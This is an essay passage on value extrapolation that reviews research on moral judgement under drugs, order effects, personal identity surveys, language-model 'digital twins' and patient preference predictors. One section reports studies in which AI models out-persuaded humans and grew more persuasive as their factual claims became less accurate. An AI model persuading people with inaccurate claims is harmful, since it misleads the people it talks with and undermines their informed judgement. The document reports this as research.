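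The patients in Bickel's study also had a special reason to welcome a lower discount rate. They were in treatment for a problem that tends to go with impulsive choices, so many of them probably wanted to become less impulsive. That wish, like Fred's hope to stop hating, would help justify the change even if it altered a value. A healthy student who enjoys spending money now might have no such wish.

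### A drug that changes judgements about harm

Molly Crockett and colleagues changed people's moral judgements without teaching or training them. In *Serotonin selectively modulates moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), they tested citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of the brain chemical serotonin. About thirty healthy volunteers took citalopram, a comparison drug and a placebo on separate days, without knowing which was which. Each time, they judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others.

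Volunteers on citalopram were more likely to judge the harm forbidden, but only when it was emotionally vivid, as when the agent would have to kill someone with their own hands. Citalopram also made volunteers less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Crockett and colleagues interpreted both results as signs of a stronger aversion to harming others. The effects were larger in people who scored high on a test of empathy.

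This design comes closer than the others to isolating a change in values. The dilemmas state what will happen, and players in the game know how much money is at stake, so new beliefs about consequences are unlikely to explain the results. The drug may still have made volunteers imagine the victim more vividly. On Sobel's account, that might count as a more accurate idea of the option rather than a change in what they valued.

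The original sample was small, but a larger experiment published by Crockett and colleagues in 2015 gives the interpretation some support. Participants chose how much money they would want for giving real electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger, and citalopram increased the amount in both cases. The task was different, so this was not a direct replication, but the consequences were real and the participants knew what they were.

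Citalopram changed the volunteers' judgements without giving them reasons, so it looks like a source of contamination by the test Carlsmith discussed, in which an influence is suspect if its effect does not depend on what it teaches. But the volunteers' judgements on placebo also depended on their serotonin, and nobody chose that level because it was good for moral reasoning. Harsanyi wanted to use the preferences people would have in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, and the experiment doesn't show which state that is. Someone who thinks killing one to save five is right will say that the drug made the volunteers squeamish, while someone who thinks it wrong may say that the drug made them more sensitive. Both are using their own moral views to decide whether the change was an improvement.

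A change in brain chemistry can alter a person's moral judgements while leaving them lucid and able to follow an argument. An operator who tests the simulated Will's reasoning could easily miss such a change.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgements are unusually stable, as one might expect given their years of practice at the kind of thinking many extrapolation procedures call for. They gave moral puzzles in different orders to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics.

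Two of the puzzles concern a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Most people find the push worse. But those who read about the push first are more likely to judge the two cases alike, apparently because their disapproval of pushing carries over to flipping the switch.

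The order of the puzzles affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. The philosophers then considered general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the earlier puzzles substantially affected whether they endorsed such principles.

An order effect can be reasonable, since someone who reads about the push first may notice something about using people and apply it to the switch. This explanation works less well for the principles, because everyone had read the same cases by then. People with the same training still came to different views depending on the order in which they had read the cases. Carlsmith expected that the values of fully informed people might depend on the order in which they learned things, and the experiment gives a real example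 of this.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case. This did not shrink the effects, which were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or expertise on the issue. The study repeats the main finding with a new sample of philosophers, although the same two researchers conducted both studies. A brief delay is a weak test of reflection, and a philosopher who spent a month on the question might do better.

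The puzzles state the consequences, so the differences between groups probably do not come from different beliefs about means. But the researchers compared people who read the puzzles in different orders, and did not observe anyone giving up a value they had held. Perhaps many philosophers had no settled view about double effect, and the order of the puzzles settled it for them. That would support Infante and colleagues, who thought that some people have no underlying preference for an economist or an AI to find. Varying the order for different copies of Will would reveal such unsettled views, but averaging their answers would not make the resulting view any more his.

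### Arguments selected to persuade

Deliberative polls try to present both sides, but an AI steering people toward a particular answer can select arguments for one side. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

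Neither result shows that the AI's messages were accurate, because a false claim can be as persuasive as a true one. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy in an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate, so at least some of the changed opinions were based on inaccurate information.

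These experiments have control groups and very large effects by the standards of political persuasion, but they aren't designed to separate beliefs from values. A person who donates after talking to an AI may care more about sick children, or may just believe that the charity is unusually good at treating them. Researchers could learn more by correcting any false claims the AI made and letting donors reconsider. If the donors took their money back, the false beliefs probably explained the donation. If they still wanted to give, their values might have changed, or they might have remembered the conclusion but forgotten the reasons for it.

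Even if false claims were corrected, an AI could still steer a simulated Will by choosing which true claims to present. The experiments also suggest that a short conversation can be enough to persuade someone, even if the persuader has no copy of the person to practise on.

### From small changes to large ones

All these people remained within the normal human range, which limits what the experiments can show about larger enhancements. An experiment can show that a certain kind of influence is possible, and a larger enhancement might well strengthen that influence. A trial in which nothing changed is much weaker evidence that an enhancement is safe, because the next increase in capacity may have effects that the first did not.

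Small effects are also hard to detect. Kable and colleagues calculated that their trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the typical spread between people. Suppose each of 20 successive enhancements reduced Will's concern for his friends by 0.05 standard deviations, for a total of one full standard deviation. A conventional trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the effect of a single enhancement.

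The operator of a simulation could run Will with and without the enhancement, as often as they liked, instead of having to compare him with better-informed people who resemble him. This would show whether the enhancement changed his answers. The operator would still have to work out whether his beliefs or his terminal values had changed, and an error in the model would affect every copy.

The tests may stop working outside the range researchers designed them for. Kable and colleagues excluded people who were extremely patient or impatient, partly because such people would have chosen the same option nearly every time, leaving little room to measure a change. A simulated person who had lived for centuries might be patient enough to choose the later reward in every trial, so their results would look stable even if their attitude to the future was still changing.

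Larger capacities could also remove some of the problems researchers find in ordinary people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers read one case at a time, and a mind that could consider every case at once might not be sensitive to their order. Nobody has tested this, and even such a mind would have acquired its habits of judgement in some order. Experience with humans also can't show what happens when someone gains a capacity that no human has. Citalopram strengthened an aversion to harm that the volunteers already had, but a new capacity might bring concerns that no existing questionnaire measures.

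## Surveys on which changes leave someone the same person

Bensinger's dilemma assumes that a mind can change so much that it no longer represents the real Will. Psychologists and philosophers have asked ordinary people which changes would have that effect. People generally think that changes to honesty, kindness and other moral traits affect who someone is more than changes to memory or intelligence do.

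### Losing a memory and losing a conscience

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Depending on the version, Jim was unchanged after the transplant, could no longer recognize objects, remembered nothing from before the accident, had no desires, or could neither tell right from wrong nor feel moved by suffering. Participants rated how much they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

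The average was 2.3 when Jim was unchanged, 2.7 when he could not recognize objects, 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. Only the loss of his conscience put the average past the neutral point of 4, and only slightly.

In another of the studies, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much the person would change. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self. Both scales ran from 0% to 100%.

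| Kind of trait | Pill removes the trait | Friend has changed after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | Not included | 38% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Participants gave more weight to memories and abilities that connect a person with others. Losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. If the simulated Will stopped caring about his friends, most participants would probably see that as a serious change in who he is.

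The two remaining studies concerned souls that move to new bodies and people who are reincarnated. The pattern was similar, even among participants who did not believe in souls or reincarnation. When 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation, they picked honesty in 89% of its pairings with non-moral traits, but intelligence in only 38% of its pairings with moral ones. Feldman and Wong (2025) reported a successful replication of this research in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*.

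### Families who have watched someone change

Living with someone who has changed is very different from imagining it, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses or partners, through online support groups for three diseases. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless and less empathetic. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

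Participants rated how much the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so severity does not explain the differences.

Strohminger and Nichols also estimated how strongly each kind of decline predicted the feeling that a patient's identity had changed, holding the others constant. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The corresponding figure for language impairment was 0.15. Memory loss had no detectable effect, and neither did changes in a set of non-moral traits that included intelligence, creativity and humour.

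The result for memory is less clear among the Alzheimer's patients alone. The coefficient was 0.28 and not statistically significant, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 114. The same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who feels that her husband has gone may judge his honesty more harshly for that reason.

### Gains in ability

All the patients were in decline, but the study of the old friend included some improvements. Remembering experiences more vividly, the item closest to Will's enlarged memory, scored 38%, better planning 39%, and knowing more words 34%. Participants also counted moral improvements as large changes. Becoming generous scored 61% and becoming empathetic 58%, compared with 71% for becoming cruel. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes a similar finding from a 2016 paper by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols, in which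 moral changes for better or worse disrupted identity more than memory loss did.

These ratings fit Rosati's worry that giving an advisor more empathy changes who the advisor is. People may also be unwilling to make that change in themselves. In a 2008 survey, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people were reluctant to take drugs that would enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self. According to Strohminger and Nichols, empathy and kindness rank highest among such traits. Some people may have refused because they thought they were kind enough already or that a pill was the wrong way to become kinder. Still, an operator who asked permission before enhancing a simulation might find people more willing to accept a better memory than greater empathy.

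If the enhanced Will has a larger memory but is as honest and loyal as before, his friends will therefore probably say he is still Will. But Strohminger and Nichols told participants that, apart from each pill's effect, Jim thought and acted as before. An operator has no such guarantee, and needs to find out whether Will's memory can be enlarged without weakening his loyalty.

Even if the operator could hold Will's moral traits fixed, his other terminal values might change. Suppose Will wants above all to live by the sea and play music. His enhanced copy is just as kind but wants to spend centuries classifying numbers. Participants gave desires and preferences fairly low scores, so many people might still recognize the copy as Will, even though it would represent him without wanting the life he wants.

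He might also judge the copy differently than his friends would. Strohminger and Nichols suggested that people's memories and desires may matter more to how they see their own identity than to how others see it. But Stanley, Henne and De Brigard (2019) cite evidence that people treat moral traits as defining themselves as well as others.

### Seeing the good self as the real one

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that participants tended to see someone's true self in whatever behaviour the participants themselves considered good. This gives an operator who has several enhanced copies of Will a reason to distrust an outside judge's opinion on which one is authentic.

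In the first study, 130 people read about characters whose behaviour had changed. Some read, for example, about a character who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treated them with respect, while others read about the reverse change. Participants judged whether the change came from the character's true self, from a "surface self" shaped by society, or from neither. They were more likely to attribute the change to the true self when the character had improved. In the second study, with 201 people, liberals and conservatives differed over which changes revealed the true self, in line with their own values.

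Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. Their 803 American participants attributed an average of 2.7 out of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 out of four bad changes and 1.5 out of four neutral ones, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Participants attributed the good change to the true self more often than the bad one in six of the eight moral cases. There was no clear difference in the case of a romantic partner, and in the case of a boss they attributed the bad change to the true self more often. On a rating scale, good changes scored higher than bad ones in all eight cases.

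Their political results were especially clear. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated how far each change came from a true self that had been there all along:

| Participants | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

The liberal changes included giving up sexism for a belief in equality, and the conservative ones included becoming patriotic. The general preference for good changes was weaker than in the original study, but the effect of politics was much stronger.

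People with a low opinion of humanity show this bias too. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found that Americans with a low opinion of others were more likely to predict that a reformed person would relapse. But even the most misanthropic of them rated improvements as truer to the self than deteriorations (5.9 versus 4.1 on a nine-point scale).

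De Freitas and colleagues then gave the stories from the first Newman study to people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. In all four countries, participants were more likely to attribute a change to the person's true self when it was good than when it was bad or neutral. The researchers chose the last three countries because people there tend to define themselves more through their relationships than Americans do. But the samples there came from universities, and in Singapore 68 of the 170 participants failed an attention check. The results are good evidence that the bias is not limited to Americans, but they do not show that it is universal.

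The philosopher Kevin Tobia has also compared moral improvement with moral deterioration. According to De Freitas and colleagues' summary of his findings, people tie the essence of the self more closely to morally good traits than to morally bad ones. This suggests that Will would seem less like himself if he became cruel than if he became kind, even if the changes were equally large.

### What this means for an outside judge

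Joshua Knobe, who co-wrote the 2014 studies, discussed a real case in which people disagree about what a man's true self is. Mark Pierpont belonged to a movement that tries to help people overcome homosexuality, and he was attracted to men. Knobe thought people's view of Pierpont's true self would depend on whether they thought a gay life was valuable. In an experiment that De Freitas and colleagues describe, participants read about a man in a similar conflict. Liberals were more likely to attribute his desire for men to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute his belief that homosexuality is wrong to it.

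Suppose an operator produces two enhanced copies of such a man, one who has accepted his sexuality and one who is no longer attracted to men. A liberal judge might call the first copy authentic, and a conservative judge might say the same of the second. Each could sincerely believe they were reporting a fact about the man. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes the writer Noah Millman, who thought that from Pierpont's own perspective, the real Pierpont was the one in conflict. Millman wrote of the desires and the repression, "They both come from him." If Millman is right, both judges would be leaving out part of the man.

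A judge could try to avoid this by always favouring what someone concludes after reflection, but many people favour reflection only selectively. De Freitas and colleagues used a story about John, a professional assassin who decides after careful thought to go on killing for money. The next day, he acts on a feeling that killing is wrong and looks for peaceful work instead. In another version, he decides to quit, but the money tempts him back. He goes against his considered decision in both versions, yet people are more inclined to call him weak-willed when he returns to killing. They seem to identify John with whichever of his reasoning or feelings leads him to do good.

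This also affects how convincing some examples of value extrapolation are. Yudkowsky's Fred wants to be free of his hatred for Steve, and most readers will be happy to extrapolate a gentler Fred. If Fred felt compassion for Steve and wanted to be rid of it, readers might be much less willing to treat the hardened Fred as his better self. In both cases Fred wants to lose a feeling he disapproves of, so anyone who accepts only the first change needs a reason other than Fred's wish.

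The bias could affect judgements about what someone values, as well as judgements about authenticity. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2015) discusses earlier evidence that people's beliefs about someone's values also seem to depend on whether they approve of what that person does. An operator therefore cannot assume that a judge will be more objective when asked only what Will values.

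Judges with different politics would reveal some of their disagreements, but they might all still prefer whichever copy seemed morally better by standards they share. The operator could test for this by showing some judges a copy that moved from one view to another, and other judges a copy that moved the opposite way. If judges in both groups tended to accept a copy when it ended up with a view they liked, their verdicts would be poor evidence about Will.

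### Whether being the same person gives someone authority

A defender of value extrapolation can reply that ordinary judgements about identity need not settle whose wishes have authority. Strohminger and Nichols quote the wife of a patient with frontotemporal dementia, who said it was as if "a different person has crawled into [his] skin." Another wife might tell a husband who has just insulted her, "That's not you, it's the illness." She may be forgiving him, or saying that she misses how he used to be. She probably doesn't mean that her husband has ceased to exist and a stranger has taken his place. She may still visit him, pay his bills and call him her husband.

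The remark also doesn't determine which of his wishes she should respect. If he asks for soup less politely than he once would have, that is no reason to refuse him. If he tries to give his savings to a stranger, she may well stop him and say that he is not himself, but a better reason to stop him would be that he no longer understands what the gift would cost him. That reason would also apply to a patient whose character had not changed, but not to one who had become rude and still understood money.

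Someone can also be the same person and still lack authority. Will at twenty was the same person he is at fifty, but what he wanted then does not decide where he should live now. Rosati allowed that an advisor can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense.

This reply seems right about what the surveys measured, because the researchers asked who someone was, not whose instructions to follow. So an operator cannot prove that a copy speaks for Will just by getting his friends to recognize him. Their reactions could still be a useful warning, just as the wife of a dementia patient may notice a coldness in him that a memory test would miss. If Will's friends talked to the enhanced copy and felt they were with a stranger, the operator would have good reason to find out what had changed before acting on the copy's wishes.

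## Tests of language models that imitate real individuals

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about a real individual and answers questions as that individual. It is a much cruder copy than a simulated Will, whom nobody can introduce to his friends yet, but researchers can compare it with the original by asking the individual the same questions. Nobody can check an extrapolated wish this way.

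A twin is a language model, trained on a vast amount of other people's writing, that copies one person's answers using some text about them. Its developers have not modelled the person's brain, memory or feelings, so moving the twin to a more capable language model improves nothing that came from the person. Tests of twins therefore cannot show whether a faithful simulation would keep its values after an enhancement. They do show what can happen when a stand-in for a person has knowledge and leanings that the person never had.

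### From interviews to questionnaires

Early researchers used language models to reproduce the opinions of whole populations and did not check how well the models imitated individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built language-model "twins" of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the twins' relative accuracy was 85%, meaning they matched people's answers 85% as often as those people repeated their own earlier answers. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, its relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

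Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that Park's data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. If someone mentions in an interview that they go to church every week, their twin can answer a survey question about religious attendance just by repeating that.

Another project, Twin-2K-500, published the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the language models imitating these people had an accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7% of the human ceiling. But they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the people themselves. Both projects relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

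### What personal data added

Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back to answer new questions. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part in 19 studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes and covered subjects such as politics, privacy, hiring and luxury goods. Each person's twin was the language model GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

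To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. They also measured the correlation across people, which is high if the twins of people who give higher answers tend to give higher answers too.

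| What the twin received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of personal answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than a short demographic description did, but they did help to rank people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic data might answer 3 for both. Twins with full data might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still off by one point for each.

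The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no personal data than to those of the people they imitated, with average distances of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins were also more accurate for people who had more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, so a method that works for one person may work poorly for another.

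The questionnaires may be partly responsible. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data, together with other participants' answers to each new question. Even with training data from 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. This suggests that a person's answers to 500 standard questions leave out much of what determines their answer to a new question.

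In other cases, the language model has the relevant information but makes little use of it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's own moral decisions and asked them to predict more. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same examples predicted about 82% of decisions in one version of the task and 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. This result is discouraging for anyone who wants a twin to represent a person's values, because the examples were of the same kind of decision the models had to predict.

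### Better informed than the original

Peng and colleagues instructed the twins to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases." The twins nevertheless gave far more correct answers to questions about hidden fees than the people they imitated, and showed more awareness of how recommendation algorithms work. They also more often chose the approach that experts in quantitative reasoning would recommend. The human participants showed the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a similar but worse option appears beside it, but the twins did not.

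These improvements were unintended, and they arose because the language model keeps its enormous knowledge even when told to imitate an ordinary person. They were also uneven. In a well-known kind of experiment on organ donation, the twins strongly favoured whichever option was the default, while the actual participants showed no such effect. In a less familiar experiment on green energy, the participants favoured the default and the twins did not. The twins seem to have reproduced the published literature in the first case and reasoned like well-informed consumers in the second.

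The twins' opinions also differed from people's. In the study of fees, the twins favoured government regulation more than people did. Learning how companies use hidden fees might lead someone to support regulation, in which case the twin's answer might be the person's better judgement. Or GPT-4.1 may tend to favour regulation whoever it is imitating.

Other results make the second explanation more plausible. The twins were also more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring algorithms and less troubled by targeted advertising. Knowing more about fees is unlikely to explain all these differences. The twins of liberal participants also exaggerated liberals' support for regulating prices, which looks like stereotyping. Still, knowledge and the model's leanings could both have contributed to the opinions about fees. Researchers could test this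 by teaching the original participants about fees and asking them again. This would compare each twin with the person it imitates, whereas Althaus estimated informed opinion from the answers of other, better-informed people.

Upgrading the language model behind a twin could distort the twin's answers. Suppose Will rates the importance of his friends at 9 out of 10, a language model with no personal data answers 5, and the twin's answer is 30% Will and 70% generic model. The twin answers 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2. If the operator then moves the twin to a cleverer model whose generic answer is 3, the twin's answer falls to 4.8. The twin could probably give thoughtful reasons for caring less about friends, but the data about Will have not changed and nobody has extended his reasoning.

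Peng and colleagues suggested that twins might be more useful as well-informed advisors than as exact copies. They described the twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans" whose values come partly from the underlying language model. Such a twin resembles Railton's fully informed advisor, except that some of its values do not come from the person it simulates. Rosati's worry about objectionable traits applies even to these twins, although they are far from fully informed.

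Researchers could ask the people being imitated whether they accept their twins' opinions as improvements on their own. None of the comparisons in the Columbia study did this. In one of its 19 studies, people found the twins' ideas more creative than those of humans when they didn't know the source, but were biased against the ideas from AI when they did. An experiment on twins' opinions would therefore probably need to hide the source too. Even then, a person's approval would have the weaknesses of any approval given after a change.

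### Predicting a change of mind

Value extrapolation depends more on predicting how someone's opinions would change than on reproducing their present ones. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested both in *HugAgent*. They interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). More than 120 people took part, and 54 remained after checks on the quality of their answers.

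To test whether it could predict current beliefs, a language model was given part of a person's interview and asked, for example, whether more reliable technology would make that person more or less favourable to cameras. To test whether it could predict changes, it was asked how the person would respond to a new situation, such as a rule that footage would be kept for only two days and viewed only after a problem, and how much reasons like privacy would then matter to them. Predictions of changes counted as correct if they were within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

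Li and colleagues also asked some participants the same questions again after two weeks to see how consistent their answers were. Only 13 people provided usable data, so the human figures are rough.

| | Current beliefs | Answers in new situations | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 69% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 68% | 80% |
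| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 73% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 63% | 82% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 66% | 58% | 18% |
| Random guessing | 52% | 43% | 47% |

The models came within about ten points of human consistency on current beliefs but did considerably worse on new situations. They struggled most to predict whether someone would change their mind at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted this correctly only 49% of the time, though it was right about the direction of a change 89% of the time. The models tended to predict no change when people did change their minds.

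Suppose an operator looking for contamination finds that a twin of Will gives the same answers before and after receiving new facts. The operator might conclude that Will's values are robust, when the model has failed to predict that the facts would change his answers. A twin can therefore make an enhancement look safer than it is, and it can also introduce changes that have nothing to do with the person.

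The models were also poor at using what they had learned about someone on one subject to predict their answers on another. GPT-4o predicted a person's answers in new situations with 63% accuracy when given their interview on the same subject, but with 45% accuracy, barely better than random guessing, when given their interview on a different subject. If the model had inferred the person's general values or way of reasoning, its accuracy should have fallen less. Longer interviews seemed to improve predictions of current beliefs but made almost no difference to predictions of how those beliefs would change, and on two of the three subjects they made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

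*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from human ones for some language models but not others. It also suggests that the simulation becomes less faithful the further the starting opinion is from one a human held. If the same is true of twins, a long extrapolation would be particularly risky, because each step starts from an opinion that the model produced and the person never expressed.

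### Whether better reasoning helps

The evidence so far is mixed on whether models that reason better are worse at imitating people, as one might expect given that people make mistakes. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning predicted answers in new situations better than the older GPT-4o, but it did slightly worse on current beliefs and on the direction of change. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not produce long chains of reasoning before it answers, had the best overall score. These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Peng and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not significantly outperform GPT-4.1 as the basis for twins.

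Reasoning can improve predictions without resembling the person's own thinking. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) trained models to predict what online shoppers would do next. Most models did notably worse when the researchers removed explanations of the shoppers' actions from the training data. But a language model had written those explanations to improve accuracy, and nobody had checked whether the shoppers thought that way.

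*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compared such invented reasons with real ones by using each to predict people's reactions to product ideas. The reasons people had given themselves worked best, and those that language models attributed to them often made the predictions worse. For example, one person doubted that plant-based ingredients would give adequate protection, so they counted against the product. A language model might list the same ingredients in the product's favour, because the product description presented them that way.

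*What People Almost Did* (2026) explains why matching someone's behaviour is not enough. A teenager may stop posting on social media out of fear of being judged, and a simulation could correctly predict this but attribute it to a lack of time. The simulation could then be wrong about how the teenager would respond to a change such as a smaller audience, which might reassure someone who is afraid but would not help someone who is busy. Enhancing a twin's reasoning also changes the situation, so it could lead to the same kind of error.

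*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) therefore proposes extracting the structure of a person's beliefs from what they say and representing it as a causal network that researchers can inspect. An operator could then correct one belief and see which conclusions change. That would bring twins closer to belief substitution, but the network would contain any mistakes people make about their own reasons. Researchers would also still have to assume which parts of the network are values, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that values can't be separated from reasoning using behaviour alone.

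### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient cannot make a medical decision, doctors and relatives often try to choose what the patient would choose if able, a standard called substituted judgement. This is a modest form of value extrapolation because it imagines the patient with a capacity they used to have, rather than a new one. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest six months earlier. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue artificial feeding.

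Earp and colleagues cite research in which relatives predicted patients' wishes only slightly better than chance when it was unclear which treatment was medically best. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in traits such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that such surveys are the wrong kind of evidence, because a 26-year-old woman's reasons for wanting to live or die are her own, not those of the average woman her age.

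Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records or answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be. Nobody had yet built one for medical use.

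They considered several objections:

- **A machine cannot appreciate the patient's reasons.** Earp and colleagues replied that nobody demands this of relatives. If S's husband remembers her saying that she would refuse artificial feeding, doctors can act on that even if he never understood why.
- **Patients may object to the method.** Someone might not want an algorithm to infer their wishes from old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people choose which sources to include or refuse a P4 altogether. S can no longer do either, and they took no position on whether to use a P4 without prior consent.
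- **The model may sound too sure of itself.** Language models can state a guess as confidently as a fact, so Earp and colleagues wanted a P4 to report how uncertain its predictions are.

The comparison with S's husband works best when S has already said what she wants. If she has only written that she hates hospitals, it matters whether she fears pain, dependence or being away from home, and language models have been unreliable at inferring people's reasons.

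*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If S's emails make clear what she would want, her family can read them, and if they contain nothing relevant, training a model on them will not reveal her preferences. A defender could answer that much of the evidence lies between these extremes, in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read, and that a model might find a pattern in them.

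The Columbia results make that defence harder to accept for now. Earp and colleagues expected personal data to give better predictions than demographic data, but personal data made the twins almost no more accurate. Those twins were not answering medical questions, and most received the data as instructions rather than as further training, so a P4 might do better. But when Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on the Twin-2K-500 data, it did not significantly outperform the ordinary version.

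A P4 could also enhance the simulated patient by accident. A language model trained on medical literature might predict what S would choose if she understood her prognosis as well as a doctor does. Many people would welcome this, since patients are supposed to understand their options before they consent. But the prediction might also reflect other people's attitudes to disability or dependence, and the family, seeing only a single prediction, might not be able to separate the two influences.

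Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life care preferences in unpredictable ways. Even a model that predicted exactly what S thought about artificial feeding before her collapse could be wrong about what she would say after living with severe illness. An extrapolator then has to decide whether the wishes of the healthy S or the sick S should take priority.

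Later work has begun to test language models on medical choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used GPT-4 to predict the choices of 50 synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. This avoids waiting for anyone to fall ill, but no synthetic patient corresponds to a real person whom the researchers could ask.

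Ahmad, a researcher at the University of Washington, was planning a test with real patients' data from the Harborview hospital, according to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. He hoped a model would eventually predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time. He could verify a prediction only if the patient survived and later confirmed that the model had made the right choice.

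This would be a rare chance for a person to judge their copy's decision, but the test could favour models that recommend treatment. Patients who die after doctors withdraw treatment cannot say whether they wanted it withdrawn. Those who recover may be glad to be alive and approve of treatment they would have refused beforehand. A model that recommended treatment for everyone might therefore score well among survivors, even if many who died would have disagreed.
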